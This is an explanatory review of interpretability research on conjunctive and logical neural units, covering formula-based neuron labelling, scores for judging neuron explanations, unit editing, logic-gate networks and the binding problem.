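There are too many formulas to test. La Rosa and Gilpin calculated that trying them all would have taken Mu and Andreas 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per unit. Mu and Andreas instead used beam search, which keeps only the few best formulas of each length and extends those by one concept. This can miss the best formula. If we keep only one formula at each step in the example, the search goes from "cat" to "cat AND white". Adding "OR car" then lowers the score to 0.35, so the search stops at "cat AND white", which scores 0.43, and never finds the label that scores 0.75.

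La Rosa and Gilpin's algorithm is guaranteed to find the label with the highest IoU, and it takes about as long as beam search. It calculates the highest IoU that any extension of a formula could reach and drops the formula if that isn't high enough. Using the algorithm, they found that when concepts overlapped, 10% to 40% of beam-search labels were not the best available. So far the method covers only convolutional image networks. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) also searches for the label with the highest IoU.

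Knowing a unit's combination rule makes this search much easier. With 1,000 concepts and three connectives, there are about 27 trillion formulas of four concepts but only 3 million of two. If we label A and B separately with two concepts each, we need to consider 6 million formulas. We can also find labels like "(cat OR dog) AND (white OR grey)", which the usual search can't produce because it builds formulas by adding one concept at a time to the end. A fuzzy unit whose operands are both ORs computes this kind of formula.

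An ordinary threshold unit could match the label "cat AND white" on a particular set of images, so a good logical label doesn't show that the unit is a strict AND.

### What a label has to pass

A label can be too general or too specific, and many common scores detect only one of these faults. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a unit that fires on the three pets in a set of six animal pictures. The correct label, "pet", and the overly general label, "animal", are both true of every picture that activates the unit, so checking only those pictures can't show which label is better. The label "dog" is too specific, but a test that uses only dog pictures would miss this because the unit fires on all of them. IoU detects both faults, giving "pet" a score of 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

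The first fault is especially likely with conjunctive units, because every input that activates A·B also contains A. Take the earlier example of two independent features that are each present in 5% of inputs, so the AND fires on 0.25%. We can compare the correct label with one that leaves out B and one that covers only half of the unit's firings:

| Label | Firings that the label covers | Labelled inputs on which the unit fires | Accuracy | Correlation | IoU |
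|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| A | 100% | 5% | 95.3% | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Half of "A and B" | 50% | 100% | 99.9% | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The label "A" is wrong on 19 of every 20 inputs it applies to, but it passes any test based on the inputs that activate the unit most strongly. Its accuracy is also high, because on most inputs the unit is inactive and A is absent.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned these two faults into tests of the scores themselves. They took a correct label and removed half of its positive cases at random, or added as many false ones as there were true ones. A reliable score should fall both times. They tried 18 scores on image and language networks and on simulated units, and required a fall in more than 90% of cases. Five scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve. (F1 and IoU always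 rank labels in the same order.)

Most failures came from rare concepts. For units that fire on more than 10% of inputs, almost every score could detect the extra labels, but many stopped detecting them as firing became rarer. Conjunctions fire rarely by design, so the choice of score matters more for them than for most units.

In another experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used units whose correct label they already knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer. They measured how well each score separated correct labels from incorrect ones, with 1 as the maximum. Correlation did best, at 0.88, while checking only the strongest activations reached 0.67. Correlation also doesn't require choosing a cutoff for when a unit counts as firing.

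These findings also weaken some of the evidence for the naming methods above. PRISM and the input test both generate text to fit a label and check whether the unit responds, so a label that covers only one of an operand's five meanings can easily pass. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) had already reported this preference for narrow labels when using AUC to search for logical formulas. For one unit in an image classifier, "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck" had an AUC of 0.96 but covered only 0.3% of images. A broader formula about public transport and motor vehicles other than cars covered 1.6% but had an AUC of 0.82. The paper's significance test can rule out a label that fits by chance, but not one that is too narrow.

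One remedy is to use generated text to check that the unit fires on inputs that match the label, and ordinary text to check that the label covers the inputs on which the unit fires. Even then, the label describes only what makes the unit fire. *FADE* (2025) also measures whether changing a feature changes the model's output as the label would lead one to expect, and finds that methods that rely on a single score often give incomplete or misleading labels. According to the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), combining measures in this way is becoming standard.

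For a conjunctive unit, we should score each operand's label and the joint label on ordinary text, and test the output label by intervention. We need the joint score because two operand labels can each score well on average and still fail on the few inputs where both operands are on.

### Detecting more than anyone can name

In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin found that 78% of the blended model's feed-forward operands were selective with the crispness penalty, variance floor and rising GELU tax. But only 38.7% of its units (7,131 of 18,432) had output patterns that decoded to a nameable category of words.

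Part of the gap came from the decoder. The vocabulary matrix fits the residual stream at the end of the network, but earlier layers represent the same information differently. A "tuned lens" corrects for this by fitting a separate linear map for each layer that translates its state into the final layer's representation. In the middle layers, it raised decoding accuracy from 5–8% to 30–36%. Counting units as nameable with either decoder raised the share of nameable units to 65.3% overall, and from 15% to 73% in one layer.

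Neither decoder produced a name for about 35% of units. The last layer had the lowest share of named units, about 10%. A better map would not help there, because the layer already uses the final arrangement. Oskin attributes the low share to these units making small adjustments to many words at once. In Oskin's June model, by contrast, nameable units were concentrated near the output, so the pattern may depend on the design or on how Oskin defined a name.

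These percentages are rough estimates of how much a person could understand:

- The count seems to rely on a list of just seven categories. A longer list could make more units nameable.
- Allowing either decoder gives each unit two chances to match a category. Decoding random output patterns in the same way would show how many matches to expect by chance.
- Selectivity is a property of an operand, while decoding applies to what a unit writes. An operand writes nothing itself, and it feeds two units with different output patterns. An operand could therefore have an obvious meaning even if neither of its units decodes to a word.

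Oskin's main example of the tuned lens is the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the", which the model completes with "worst". With the ordinary decoder, related words appear only in layers 9 to 11. With the tuned lens, "worst" appears in the feed-forward output of layer 3 and "opposite" in that of layer 5. Oskin concludes that the middle layers compute an antonym before the last layers select the word. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. "Worst" is fifth in the layer-3 list, behind "confusion", "highlight", "main" and "frustration", and with so many layers and positions, a few relevant words could appear by chance. Removing the layer-5 output and checking whether "worst" becomes less likely would be a stronger test.

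### Concepts on one unit and concepts on many

Naming single units works only if individual units represent individual concepts. Oskin tested this by removing AND units from the blended model. Removing any one unit typically barely changed the loss, while removing all of them raised it by 0.65 nats. This could mean that many units duplicate the same few conjunctions, or that each conjunction is represented by a pattern across many units.

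To tell these apart, Oskin removed all the AND units in a layer and then restored a simplified version of their combined output. The simplified version could vary along only r directions. If the units are mostly copies of one another, a small r should be enough:

| | Layer 0 | Layers 9 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Directions needed to restore the layer's effect | 4 (for 95%) | about 256 |
| Units involved in each direction | about 180 | 15 to 40 |
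| Correlation of the best single unit with a direction | above 0.9 | 0.4 to 0.7 |

In layer 0, a reader who understands one copy understands the whole group. In the deep layers, the AND units together need about 256 directions, and no single unit closely matches any of the directions that matter.

The low correlation between the directions and single units is better evidence that concepts are spread out than the number of directions. The number alone doesn't show this, because 256 units with one separate concept each would also need 256 directions. But the correlation depends on how Oskin chose the directions, since a method that picks them to reconstruct the total output efficiently can mix several units together even if each unit has its own clear meaning.

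The strongest activity was also a poor guide to what affected the network's predictions. In every layer, one pattern accounted for 74% to 90% of the variation in the AND units' activity, but in layer 10, restoring that pattern alone recovered only 3.7% of the lost performance. Anyone who names the most active patterns first could therefore spend a lot of effort on ones that matter little.

Simple properties of tokens were easier to find. For five of them, Oskin compared the best single AND unit in layer 10 with the best weighted combination of all the AND units, using AUC on held-out text:

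| Property of the token | All AND units combined | Best single unit |
|---|---|---|
| Newline | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Digit | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Punctuation | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Start of a word | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Capitalised word | 0.82 | 0.75 |

Newlines and digits seem to have their own units. For capitalised words, the best unit ranks a random pair of tokens wrongly a quarter of the time, so "localised" is too strong a word for this property. The scores in the combined column are probably too low as well. A combination can always match the best single unit's score, so a lower score means Oskin's fit was imperfect.

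More abstract concepts were spread across more units. The clearest example was a direction that responds to the boundaries of clauses and sentences, including words like "But", "If" and "When". It involved 21 units, and none of them reproduced it alone.

When a concept is spread across many units, we can name the group of units. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, found such groups in ordinary language models. They recorded a feed-forward layer's activations on many tokens in a table, then approximated that table as the product of two smaller ones. The first lists which units belong to each group, and the second lists how strongly each group contributes at each token. The second table has no negative entries, so groups can only add to one another. To name a group, we can use this table to find the tokens where the group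 contributes most.

The groups for the seven days of the week shared a core of units, and each day also had its own units. Shafran and colleagues tested these names in GPT-2 Large by amplifying the units after the prompt "I think that". Amplifying the shared core raised the scores of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the units exclusive to Monday raised Monday's score by 2.0 and lowered every other day's. The results were slightly less clean for some days (Thursday's units also raised Wednesday's score by 0.6), but the main effects matched the names. The method has been tested with at most 400 groups per layer, far fewer than the number of features a layer probably contains.

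### Installing "king" and "France"

Interventions can also test whether a unit's operands work as separate, nameable inputs. Oskin did this by replacing both operands, A and B, of one AND unit in layer 6 without changing the unit's formula. To set A's incoming weights, Oskin averaged the layer's input over contexts that contained the concept "king" and subtracted the average over contexts that didn't. The same procedure with "France" gave B's weights.

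On new contexts, A fired when "king" was present and B fired when "France" was. Their product peaked at 0.35 when both were present and was 0 when only one or neither was. (These zeros must be rounded, because a product of sigmoids is never exactly 0.) Oskin attributes the modest peak to the difficulty of representing both concepts strongly at a single token. Two operands at 0.59 would give a product of 0.35.

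The edit shows that a person can choose two concepts and get a working detector for their conjunction. It doesn't show that the names given to operands the model learned itself are correct. Oskin reports only the unit's activation, not any change in the model's predictions, and tried only one pair of concepts in one unit.

GELU units with a suitable threshold did almost as well as fuzzy units in Oskin's later test with hand-set weights, so Oskin's earlier claim that a GELU unit can't be edited this way is too strong.

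Choosing what an edited unit should write is a separate problem. The obvious choice for "France" is the vocabulary's own pattern for that word. Oskin compared this with the average difference in a middle layer's state between contexts with and without the concept. The target was the model's predictions when the text really did mention France. The table gives the distance from that target, measured as KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical:

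| Concept | No edit | Average difference | Vocabulary pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.77 | 0.45 | 13 to 30 |
| Ocean | 0.60 | 0.31 | 13 to 30 |

The average difference promoted related words such as "Paris" and "French", while the vocabulary pattern mostly promoted the word "France" itself. A pattern can therefore represent a concept without decoding to its name, which is another reason to doubt that the undecodable 35% of units are meaningless.

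### How far an edit spreads

If a unit detects one specific thing, changing its output weights should affect only the inputs on which it fires. Oskin tested this by adding a word's vocabulary pattern to a unit's output weights, so that the unit promoted that word whenever it fired. Oskin scaled each edit to have the same effect where the unit fired, then measured how much the model's predictions changed everywhere else.

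Compared with GELU units in the baseline model, the fuzzy units' advantage depended on depth:

| Layers | How many times less the fuzzy edits leaked |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | 1.4 |
| 3–5 | 2.9 |
| 6–8 | 184 |
| 9–11 | 52 |

Oskin doesn't count the small differences in the first half as an advantage. The comparison there also covers few units, because layers 1, 2 and 4 had no fuzzy unit that fired strongly enough to edit.

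Much of the advantage in deeper layers follows from the way Oskin measured it. Editing a unit's output weights has no effect at a token where the unit's output is zero. A crisp product is almost exactly zero when it is off, while a GELU unit often has a small nonzero output. When Oskin measured the change over all tokens, including those where the units fired, the results were much closer (0.019 for fuzzy units and 0.026 for GELU). The changes from fuzzy edits were better confined to the intended tokens, but the total change was not much smaller.

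Within the blended model, Oskin compared 294 units to see what predicts a contained edit. The following are rank correlations with leakage, so a negative number means less leakage:

| Property of the unit | Correlation with leakage |
|---|---|
| Fires crisply | −0.56 |
| Fires often | +0.43 |
| Writes something that decodes to a word | +0.48 |
| Has a high fuzzy share | +0.15 |

Edits to the crispest units leaked about 370 times less than edits to the least crisp ones, while edits to nameable units leaked more than edits to others. This makes sense because a crisp unit might respond to commas, dates and surnames. Editing that unit would leave all other tokens alone, so the edit would count as well contained even though the unit has no single meaning. A contained edit is therefore useful for changing a model safely, but it isn't evidence for a unit's name.

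Depth may explain some of these correlations. Most of the leaky units with diffuse firing were in layer 0, and the crisp ones were in deep layers. Comparing units within the same layer would show whether crispness still predicts containment.

### Penalising units that fire together

The blended model often had hundreds of units that fired together on the same concept, so changing the concept meant changing all of them. Oskin tried to prevent this by adding another penalty to the training loss:

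penalty = λ × average of R² over all pairs of different operands in a layer

Here R is the correlation between two operands' values over a batch of text. The penalty applies to pairs of As, pairs of Bs, and the A and B of the same unit, so it should also discourage units in which one operand duplicates the other.

The penalty works against reuse, because shared building blocks cause correlation. For example, if both a "king" detector and a "queen" detector rely on a "royalty" feature, that feature is on whenever either of them is. Oskin trained the model with several penalty strengths:

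| λ | Average size of R | Units that read each concept | Pieces needed to describe a unit's input | Selective operands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 20.8 | 2.2 | 78.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.11 | 7.6 | 1.2 | 71.2% |
| 0.03 | 0.05 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 63.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 2.7 | 9.4 | 51.6% |
| 1 | 0.016 | 1.4 | 14.9 | 62.2% |

At the penalty's strongest setting, each concept fed far fewer later units, but each unit drew on many more separate inputs. This made a typical unit easier to change but harder to describe. Fewer operands were selective. Prediction quality stayed about the same, with LAMBADA accuracy at 23.9%, compared with 23.2% without the penalty.

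Without the penalty, editing a concept required changing a median of 562 units that fired together, and the unintended changes grew with the strength of the edit. With the penalty, Oskin could edit a single unit, and the unintended changes stayed around 0.0001, roughly a hundredth of their size without it. The penalty helped mainly by eliminating units that caused large unintended changes when edited. These changes reached 0.1 for some units in the original model, but no more than about 0.003 for any unit in the new one. The best units in the original model still caused smaller unintended changes than the best units in the new one.

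Oskin describes this as moving a concept from 562 units to one, but the measurements don't establish that. The 562 units fire together, and the penalty directly discourages units from firing together, so such groups had to shrink. The concept could instead have been split among units that fire at different times. Elsewhere in the paper, Oskin says the penalty spreads each concept more widely rather than concentrating it.

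Oskin's own example supports the second description. After "The cat is much bigger", the model with the penalty predicts "than". Three components contribute most to that word's score:

| Component | Contribution to the score of "than" |
|---|---|
| Feed-forward unit that fires on "longer" and "more" | +2.9 |
| Attention head that reads "bigger" | +2.9 |
| Feed-forward unit that fires on "more", "less" and "weaker" | +1.9 |

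Two units respond to comparatives here, so changing only one would leave much of the prediction in place. Still, a person can see from this table why the model predicted "than". The same three components were responsible in the other comparative prompts Oskin tried.

The prediction depended on about 15 effective contributors, compared with about 1,200 in the GELU model. The same design without the penalty had about 31, so the penalty accounts for only a small part of the reduction. These counts include only what each component adds directly to the word's score, not its effects through later layers, so a complete explanation would be longer. The list seems to be this short only for predictions that rely on feed-forward units. For "not" or "be" after "They will never", the contributions were spread over hundreds of components.

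The greatest uncertainty is whether a model that reuses features so little can handle unfamiliar combinations. A shared "royalty" feature might help more with a sentence about an unusual kind of monarch than separate detectors for familiar cases would. Oskin didn't measure this, testing the models only on the usual benchmarks and on text similar to the training data. One test would be to leave certain combinations of familiar words out of the training text and compare how well models trained with and without the penalty predict them.

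## Reading formulas and compositional structure from the units

Even if every unit in a layer has a reliable name, a reader still has to work out what the units compute together. When the units are crisp ANDs, ORs and NOTs, their connections form a logical formula. That formula may be too long to understand, and it may leave out something important, such as which of two objects is red.

### Any truth table can become an OR of ANDs

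Consider XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is present. Two rows of its truth table are true, so we can write one AND for each and join them with an OR:

(A AND NOT B) OR (NOT A AND B)

Every Boolean function, meaning any rule that turns a list of 0s and 1s into a 0 or a 1, can be written as an OR of ANDs, with one AND for each row of the truth table where the output is 1. Each AND is true only on its own row, so the OR is true on exactly those rows. This is called disjunctive normal form, and a layer of AND units followed by an OR unit can compute it, as in KBANN.

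*Making Logic Learnable With Neural Networks* (Brudermueller, Shung and colleagues, 2020) notes that a formula that takes one AND from each positive training example only memorises the examples. The formula becomes shorter and more general when we drop conditions. If "A and B" and "A and not B" both lead to a positive answer, we can replace them with "A". Each condition we drop doubles the number of inputs an AND covers, including inputs that never appeared in training.

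The choice of form also affects the formula's length. Suppose a rule requires at least one member of each of ten pairs: (A₁ OR B₁) AND (A₂ OR B₂), and so on. The rule needs ten clauses as an AND of ORs, but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 as an OR of ANDs, one for each way of choosing a member from every pair.

### Parity has readable parts and an unreadable formula

Dropping conditions doesn't simplify the formula for parity. Of the 16 strings of four bits, eight have an odd number of 1s, so we start with eight ANDs of four conditions each. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so an AND that ignored one bit would accept as many even strings as odd ones. Parity of n bits therefore needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ ANDs with n conditions each, or 524,288 ANDs for 20 bits.

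Each of those ANDs is easy to read, but no single unit corresponds to the short description, "the number of 1s is odd", and a person who read them all might still miss it.

More layers can make the circuit much smaller. We can compute the XOR of the first two bits, then the XOR of that result with the third bit, and so on. Each XOR takes two AND-NOTs and an OR, so 20 bits need only 57 gates. Each XOR's output also has a clear meaning, since it is the parity of the bits so far.

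A trained network may use neither method. In Oskin's parity test, 16 fuzzy units in one layer reached at least 75% accuracy on strings of eight bits. An OR of 16 ANDs could match at most 16 of the 128 odd strings, for an accuracy of about 56%. The units were probably using weighted sums of many bits as operands, so it would be a mistake to interpret them as a list of simple ANDs.

### Networks built entirely from logical units

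One way to know a network's formula is to choose it before training. *Interpretable neural networks based on continuous-valued logic and multicriteria decision operators* (Csiszár, Csiszár and Dombi, 2019) fixes the logical operations in the hidden layers and trains only the first layer. For points on a plane, each first-layer unit learns a line, and an AND of three units could mark out a triangle. Then only the lines need interpreting, but the designer has to know in advance how to combine them.

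In *Neural Logic Rule Layers* (Reimann and Schwung, 2019), the network learns which logical operations to apply. Learned gates in each layer control which inputs are negated, which are included, and whether they are combined with AND or OR. Two such layers can represent formulas in either conjunctive or disjunctive normal form. In a test on ten functions of two inputs, the best networks learned AND perfectly, but no network scored above 88.1% on XOR.

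The same networks also learned to average their two inputs with 100% accuracy, although averaging isn't a logical operation. They could do this because their gates can take values between 0 and 1. A good fit alone therefore doesn't show that a network has learned a logical rule. A reader also has to check that the gates have settled near 0 or 1.

### Neural Logic Networks

Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, address this by rounding the weights after training. Each AND unit has a weight between −1 and 1 for every input. A weight of 1 means that the unit requires the input, −1 means that it forbids it and 0 means that it ignores it. Weights in between represent how likely the requirement or prohibition is. If c is the degree to which an input is present, the unit multiplies together one factor per input:

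1 − w(1 − c) for a positive weight w, and 1 − |w|c for a negative one

Perreault and colleagues give the example of a unit with weights of 0.80 for "ball", −0.65 for "green" and 0.15 for "heavy". Rounding turns these into 1, −1 and 0, which gives "a ball that is not green":

| Object | Output before rounding | Output after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Light ball, not green | 0.85 | 1 |
| Light green ball | 0.30 | 0 |
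| Heavy block, not green | 0.20 | 0 |

The rounding procedure sets one weight at a time to whichever value, 0 or ±1, gives the lower loss on the training data. A pruning step then removes conditions that don't help.

The network has one layer of AND units and one of OR units, so its formula is in disjunctive normal form. The OR units can't negate their inputs, which prevents the sign changes that would let a hidden AND unit act as an OR. Dead units are a problem here too, so Perreault and colleagues restart them with random weights after every pass through the data.

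The design also allows for relevant facts that are missing from the data. Suppose the network has to recognise green balls but has no information about colour. The best available rule is "if it is a ball", which is often wrong. Each AND unit therefore has a multiplier, which estimates how often the target is present when the rule's conditions hold. If the rule covers 200 balls and 60 are green, the multiplier is 0.3. Each OR unit has a similar number for how often the target is present when none of its rules fire. A reader can use these numbers to spot rules that may be incomplete, but can't tell from them whether a condition is missing or the labels contain errors.

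Perreault and colleagues handle missing values in individual records separately. If a patient's test result is missing, each rule uses a learned probability that the result would have met its condition.

They compared the method with an earlier network of AND and OR units, the Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL). F1 is a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, with 100 as the maximum:

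| Dataset | Rules in the true formula | New method: F1 | New method: rules | RRL: F1 | RRL: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 8 | 100 | 8 | 100 | 314 |
| MONK-2 | 15 | 79.2 | 19 | 95.3 | 101 |
| Kidney disease | unknown | 98.1 | 7 | 98.9 | 35 |
| Adult income | unknown | 65.4 | 69 | 80.3 | 2,855 |

In tic-tac-toe, the task was to tell from a finished board whether X had won. The new method found exactly the eight winning lines. RRL was equally accurate but used about 40 times as many rules.

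MONK-2 shows that a more accurate model isn't always more readable. The correct answer is "yes" when exactly two of six attributes have their first value. This rule is short in English, but in disjunctive normal form it takes 15 ANDs of six conditions each. The new method recovered about half of these ANDs, while RRL recovered none but was much more accurate.

Perreault and colleagues attribute the difference to RRL's last layer, which adds up the rules with learned weights. A decision can therefore depend on hundreds of rules, even if each one is simple. The feed-forward layers of a transformer also end in a weighted sum, so in this respect Oskin's language models are more like RRL than like the readable network.

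For kidney disease, they merged five trained networks and found four rules that together classify all 400 patients correctly. One is:

IF albumin is not zero AND haemoglobin is below 14.9 AND packed cell volume is below 48.3, THEN the patient has chronic kidney disease.

Another rule has a single condition: if the patient has diabetes, then the patient has chronic kidney disease. This holds in this small dataset, but many people with diabetes have healthy kidneys. Perreault and colleagues warn that the perfect score doesn't prove the rules correct. Readability is useful here because a doctor can spot the bad rule immediately.

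A formula can also reproduce all the training answers and still differ from the intended rule. In one preliminary run on tic-tac-toe, the network learned the rows and columns but replaced the two diagonals with "if a diagonal has no O on it, X wins". This rule was perfectly accurate on finished boards, but it would classify an empty board as a win for X.

### Networks of logic gates

The logic-gate networks mentioned earlier are much larger, and researchers build them mainly for speed. Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, connect each unit to just two randomly chosen units in the previous layer. These connections stay fixed, and training only selects what the unit does with its two inputs. The 16 possibilities are:

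| Type | Number | Example | Soft version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND, with or without negated inputs | 4 | A and not B | A − AB |
| OR, with or without negated inputs | 4 | A or B | A + B − AB |
| XOR and its opposite | 2 | exactly one of A and B | A + B − 2AB |
| One input, possibly negated | 4 | A | A |
| Constant | 2 | always 0 | 0 |

The soft versions of the gates accept any values from 0 to 1, and they include the two units in Oskin's fuzzy pair. During training, each unit computes all 16 soft gates and outputs their weighted average. The weights come from softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. After training, replacing each unit with the gate that has the largest weight leaves only Boolean operations, which computers execute very quickly.

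With 384,000 gates, such a network classified 98.47% of handwritten digits correctly on the MNIST dataset. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, accuracy was only 62.14% with 5.12 million gates. *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2024) improved on this by arranging gates into small trees and applying the same tree across the whole image. *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* (2026) describes a tree in which two gates each read two inputs and a third combines their outputs, which can compute "(A and B) or (C and D)". *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* reports that the 2024 design reached 85% on CIFAR-10 with fewer than 29 million gates.

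### What hardening the gates can lose

Keeping only one gate per unit changes what the network computes. When only one input is present, a unit that is 60% AND and 40% OR outputs 0.4, but it outputs 0 once it becomes a pure AND.

Petersen and colleagues found that reducing each unit to a single gate lowered accuracy on MNIST by less than 0.1%, because most units had already settled on one gate. *LILogic Net* (2025), which also learns the connections, reports a similarly small final drop in accuracy. Larger networks can do worse. In a 12-layer network for CIFAR-10, *Mind the Gap* found that 49.81% of units were about as far from settling on one gate after training as before it, so they had no single gate for a person to read. Adding random noise to the choice of gate, and using only one gate at a time in the forward pass, left no such units and reduced the drop in accuracy by 98%.

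*Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Gerlach, 2026) proves that even nearly decided units don't guarantee a good hard network. In an example like the one in the proof, 1,000 units each put 99% of their weight on "always 0" and 1% on "always 1". Each outputs 0.01, so their sum is 10. If 10 is the correct answer, the soft network is perfect. Hardening keeps only the most likely gate in each unit, so every unit outputs 0 and the sum becomes 0. A hard network with any ten units set to "always 1" and the rest to "always 0" would have been correct.

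In Gerlach's experiments on CIFAR-10, small networks that switched to hard gates two thirds of the way through training reached 66.4% accuracy, compared with 64.6% for networks that switched only at the end. Schedules that hardened one unit at a time did not consistently improve on hardening all units at once.

The same problem arises when we describe a fuzzy unit in a language model as "A and B". The description refers to a hardened version of the unit, and many small deviations from it can add up. To test the description, we could replace the operands with exact 0s and 1s throughout a layer and measure how much the loss rises.

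### Has anyone read the circuits?

People have read small circuits, but large ones remain mostly unread. Petersen and colleagues counted the gates of each type in a CIFAR-10 network with four layers of 12,000 units. The first layer had many ANDs and ORs, the middle layers often just passed on one input, and XOR and its negation were the most common gates in the last layer. These counts show which operations the circuit uses but not what it detects. They also suggest that the circuit would be hard to read, since XOR makes normal forms so long. The random connections are another obstacle, because a unit's two inputs may be unrelated.

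Reading formulas from units has worked better on smaller tasks with exact answers. *Mind the Gap* cites work that used logic-gate networks to extract the rules of cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to their neighbours. *Learning with Boolean threshold functions* (2026) trained a different kind of Boolean unit to multiply binary numbers. The training method was not given the wiring or the choice of gates, but it produced a circuit with nine units, one more than the smallest possible circuit made from comparable gates. Adler and colleagues recovered a formula from the weights of an ordinary network, in a task where every input had exactly one partner.

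Another option is to start with the circuit. In *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026), training produces a Boolean circuit, and each gate then becomes a known group of ReLU units. For inputs of 0s and 1s, the network computes exactly what the circuit does. This match is not guaranteed for inputs in between, and further training can destroy it.

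*How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate* (2026) replaces every block of a trained attention network with a logical circuit. Each circuit only has to match its block over the range of features that occur in the data for one task. This keeps the circuit small, but it also means that the circuit describes only how the network handles that task. Another difficulty is that each circuit receives slightly wrong inputs from the one before it.

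### One unit with 134 logic nodes

Translating a network into logic doesn't always help a reader, and Brudermueller and colleagues provide an extreme example. They trained ordinary networks on medical data and converted them into circuits of AND and NOT gates. One first-layer unit took in a patient's blood pressure, haemoglobin, urea and creatinine. With each input rounded to four bits, the unit became a circuit of 134 nodes.

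The circuit is so long because it carries out binary arithmetic. The original unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up, which takes one line of ordinary mathematics, but in logic every carried digit needs its own gates. We can read any of these gates, but that doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. For example, one node is true when a particular bit of the haemoglobin value is 1 and two particular bits of the blood pressure value differ, which has no medical meaning.

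The translation did show that the rounded unit's output doesn't depend on urea or creatinine. This may not be true of the original unit, because rounding could have turned small weights into zeros.

Formulas can also be checked automatically. A program called a SAT solver can search for inputs that make a formula true, which lets researchers look for dangerous cases without reading the circuit. The longest search that Brudermueller and colleagues report took about six hours, on a circuit of more than 900,000 nodes. They say that people can usefully read only small circuits, so a machine can check some exact formulas that a person can't understand.

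### Which features belong to the same thing?

A formula can also be short and correct but describe less than its name suggests. Consider two pictures:

- Picture 1 has a red square and a blue circle.
- Picture 2 has a red circle and a blue square.

One picture shows a red square and a blue circle, and another shows a red circle and a blue square. Both contain the features red, blue, square and circle, so a unit that computes "red AND square" from these features fires on both, although only the first contains a red square. Disjunctive normal form can express any function of its inputs, but even a longer formula can't distinguish the pictures because their inputs are identical. This is the binding problem, in which the network has to represent which features belong together as well as which ones are present.

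An AND unit works if both operands read features of the same object. In an image network, the unit can read one small region at a time. In a transformer, it can act at one token after attention has brought in the relevant features. In "the red square and the blue circle", for example, attention can bring "red" to "square". The AND would then be correct, but attention would have bound the color to the shape. If attention brought "blue" instead, the AND unit could not detect the error.

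Oskin edited a unit to detect "king" and "France". The unit's response to the two concepts together doesn't show that it detects the king of France, because "the king of Spain visited France" also contains both concepts.

### Properties and relations

"Red" is a property of one thing, while "chases" is a relation between two. "The dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog" contain the same words, so an AND of "dog", "chases" and "cat" gives the same output for both. Distinguishing them requires operands that include a role, such as "the dog is the chaser" and "the cat is the one being chased".

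Roles solve the problem for one sentence but not for a general rule. "If x chases y, then y runs away" applies to any two animals. Without variables such as x and y, a formula needs a separate AND for each ordered pair, or 9,900 ANDs for 100 animals. Perreault and colleagues draw the same distinction between their networks, which learn rules about features, and some other systems, which learn rules about relations by filling in a template that a person provides.

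Two of the datasets used by Perreault and colleagues show the difference. The eight tic-tac-toe rules list each winning line separately, while a rule with variables could simply require three Xs in a line anywhere on the board. The other dataset describes a balance scale with a weight and a distance on each side. The scale tips toward the side where weight times distance is larger. Perreault and colleagues note that their network could encode this relation between two quantities only by listing all 625 possible cases. The network's F1 score on this dataset was below 58.

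A unit can encode a particular relation in its weights, as InceptionV1's car detector does with windows above wheels. But the network can't apply the relation "above" to other pairs of objects without learning new weights.

### Binding with tensor products

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a general way to represent which features belong together. One list of numbers represents a role, and another represents whatever fills it. Multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other gives a table called their tensor product.

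In the two pictures, we can treat shapes as roles and colours as fillers. Let red be (1, 0) and blue be (0, 1), and let square be (1, 0) and circle be (0, 1). We make a table for each object and add the tables together:

| | Picture 1: square | Picture 1: circle | Picture 2: square | Picture 2: circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The pictures now have different representations. To find the colour of the square, we multiply the table by the list for "square", which picks out the square column. This gives red for picture 1 and blue for picture 2.

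Each entry is a product of two numbers, like the output of an AND unit. But tensor products multiply the features of each object before adding up the objects. If we add first, both pictures have the colours (1, 1) and the shapes (1, 1), and multiplying these gives the same table of 1s for both. An AND unit that reads the features of a whole scene makes this mistake.

Tensor products also let the same method retrieve any filler from any role, including in combinations that never occurred in training. With longer lists, each colour or shape can be a pattern across many units instead of a single unit. The method recovers the fillers exactly if the roles' patterns are at right angles to one another. Otherwise, the fillers interfere with one another, as features do in superposition.

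The main drawback of tensor products is their size. A filler of 768 numbers and a role of 10 numbers produce a table of 7,680. If that table becomes the filler in a larger structure, the size multiplies again. The roles also have to be distinct. With a red square and a blue square, "square" can't serve as the role for both, so the network needs something like "the object on the left". Tensor products also don't separate the objects in the first place, so some other mechanism, such as attention or position in the image, has to supply each object's features together.

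### What a conjunctive unit can establish

| Statement | What the network needs |
|---|---|
| Something is red and something is square | An AND of features from the whole scene |
| One thing is both red and square | An AND whose operands describe the same thing |
| The dog chases the cat | An AND of features that include roles |
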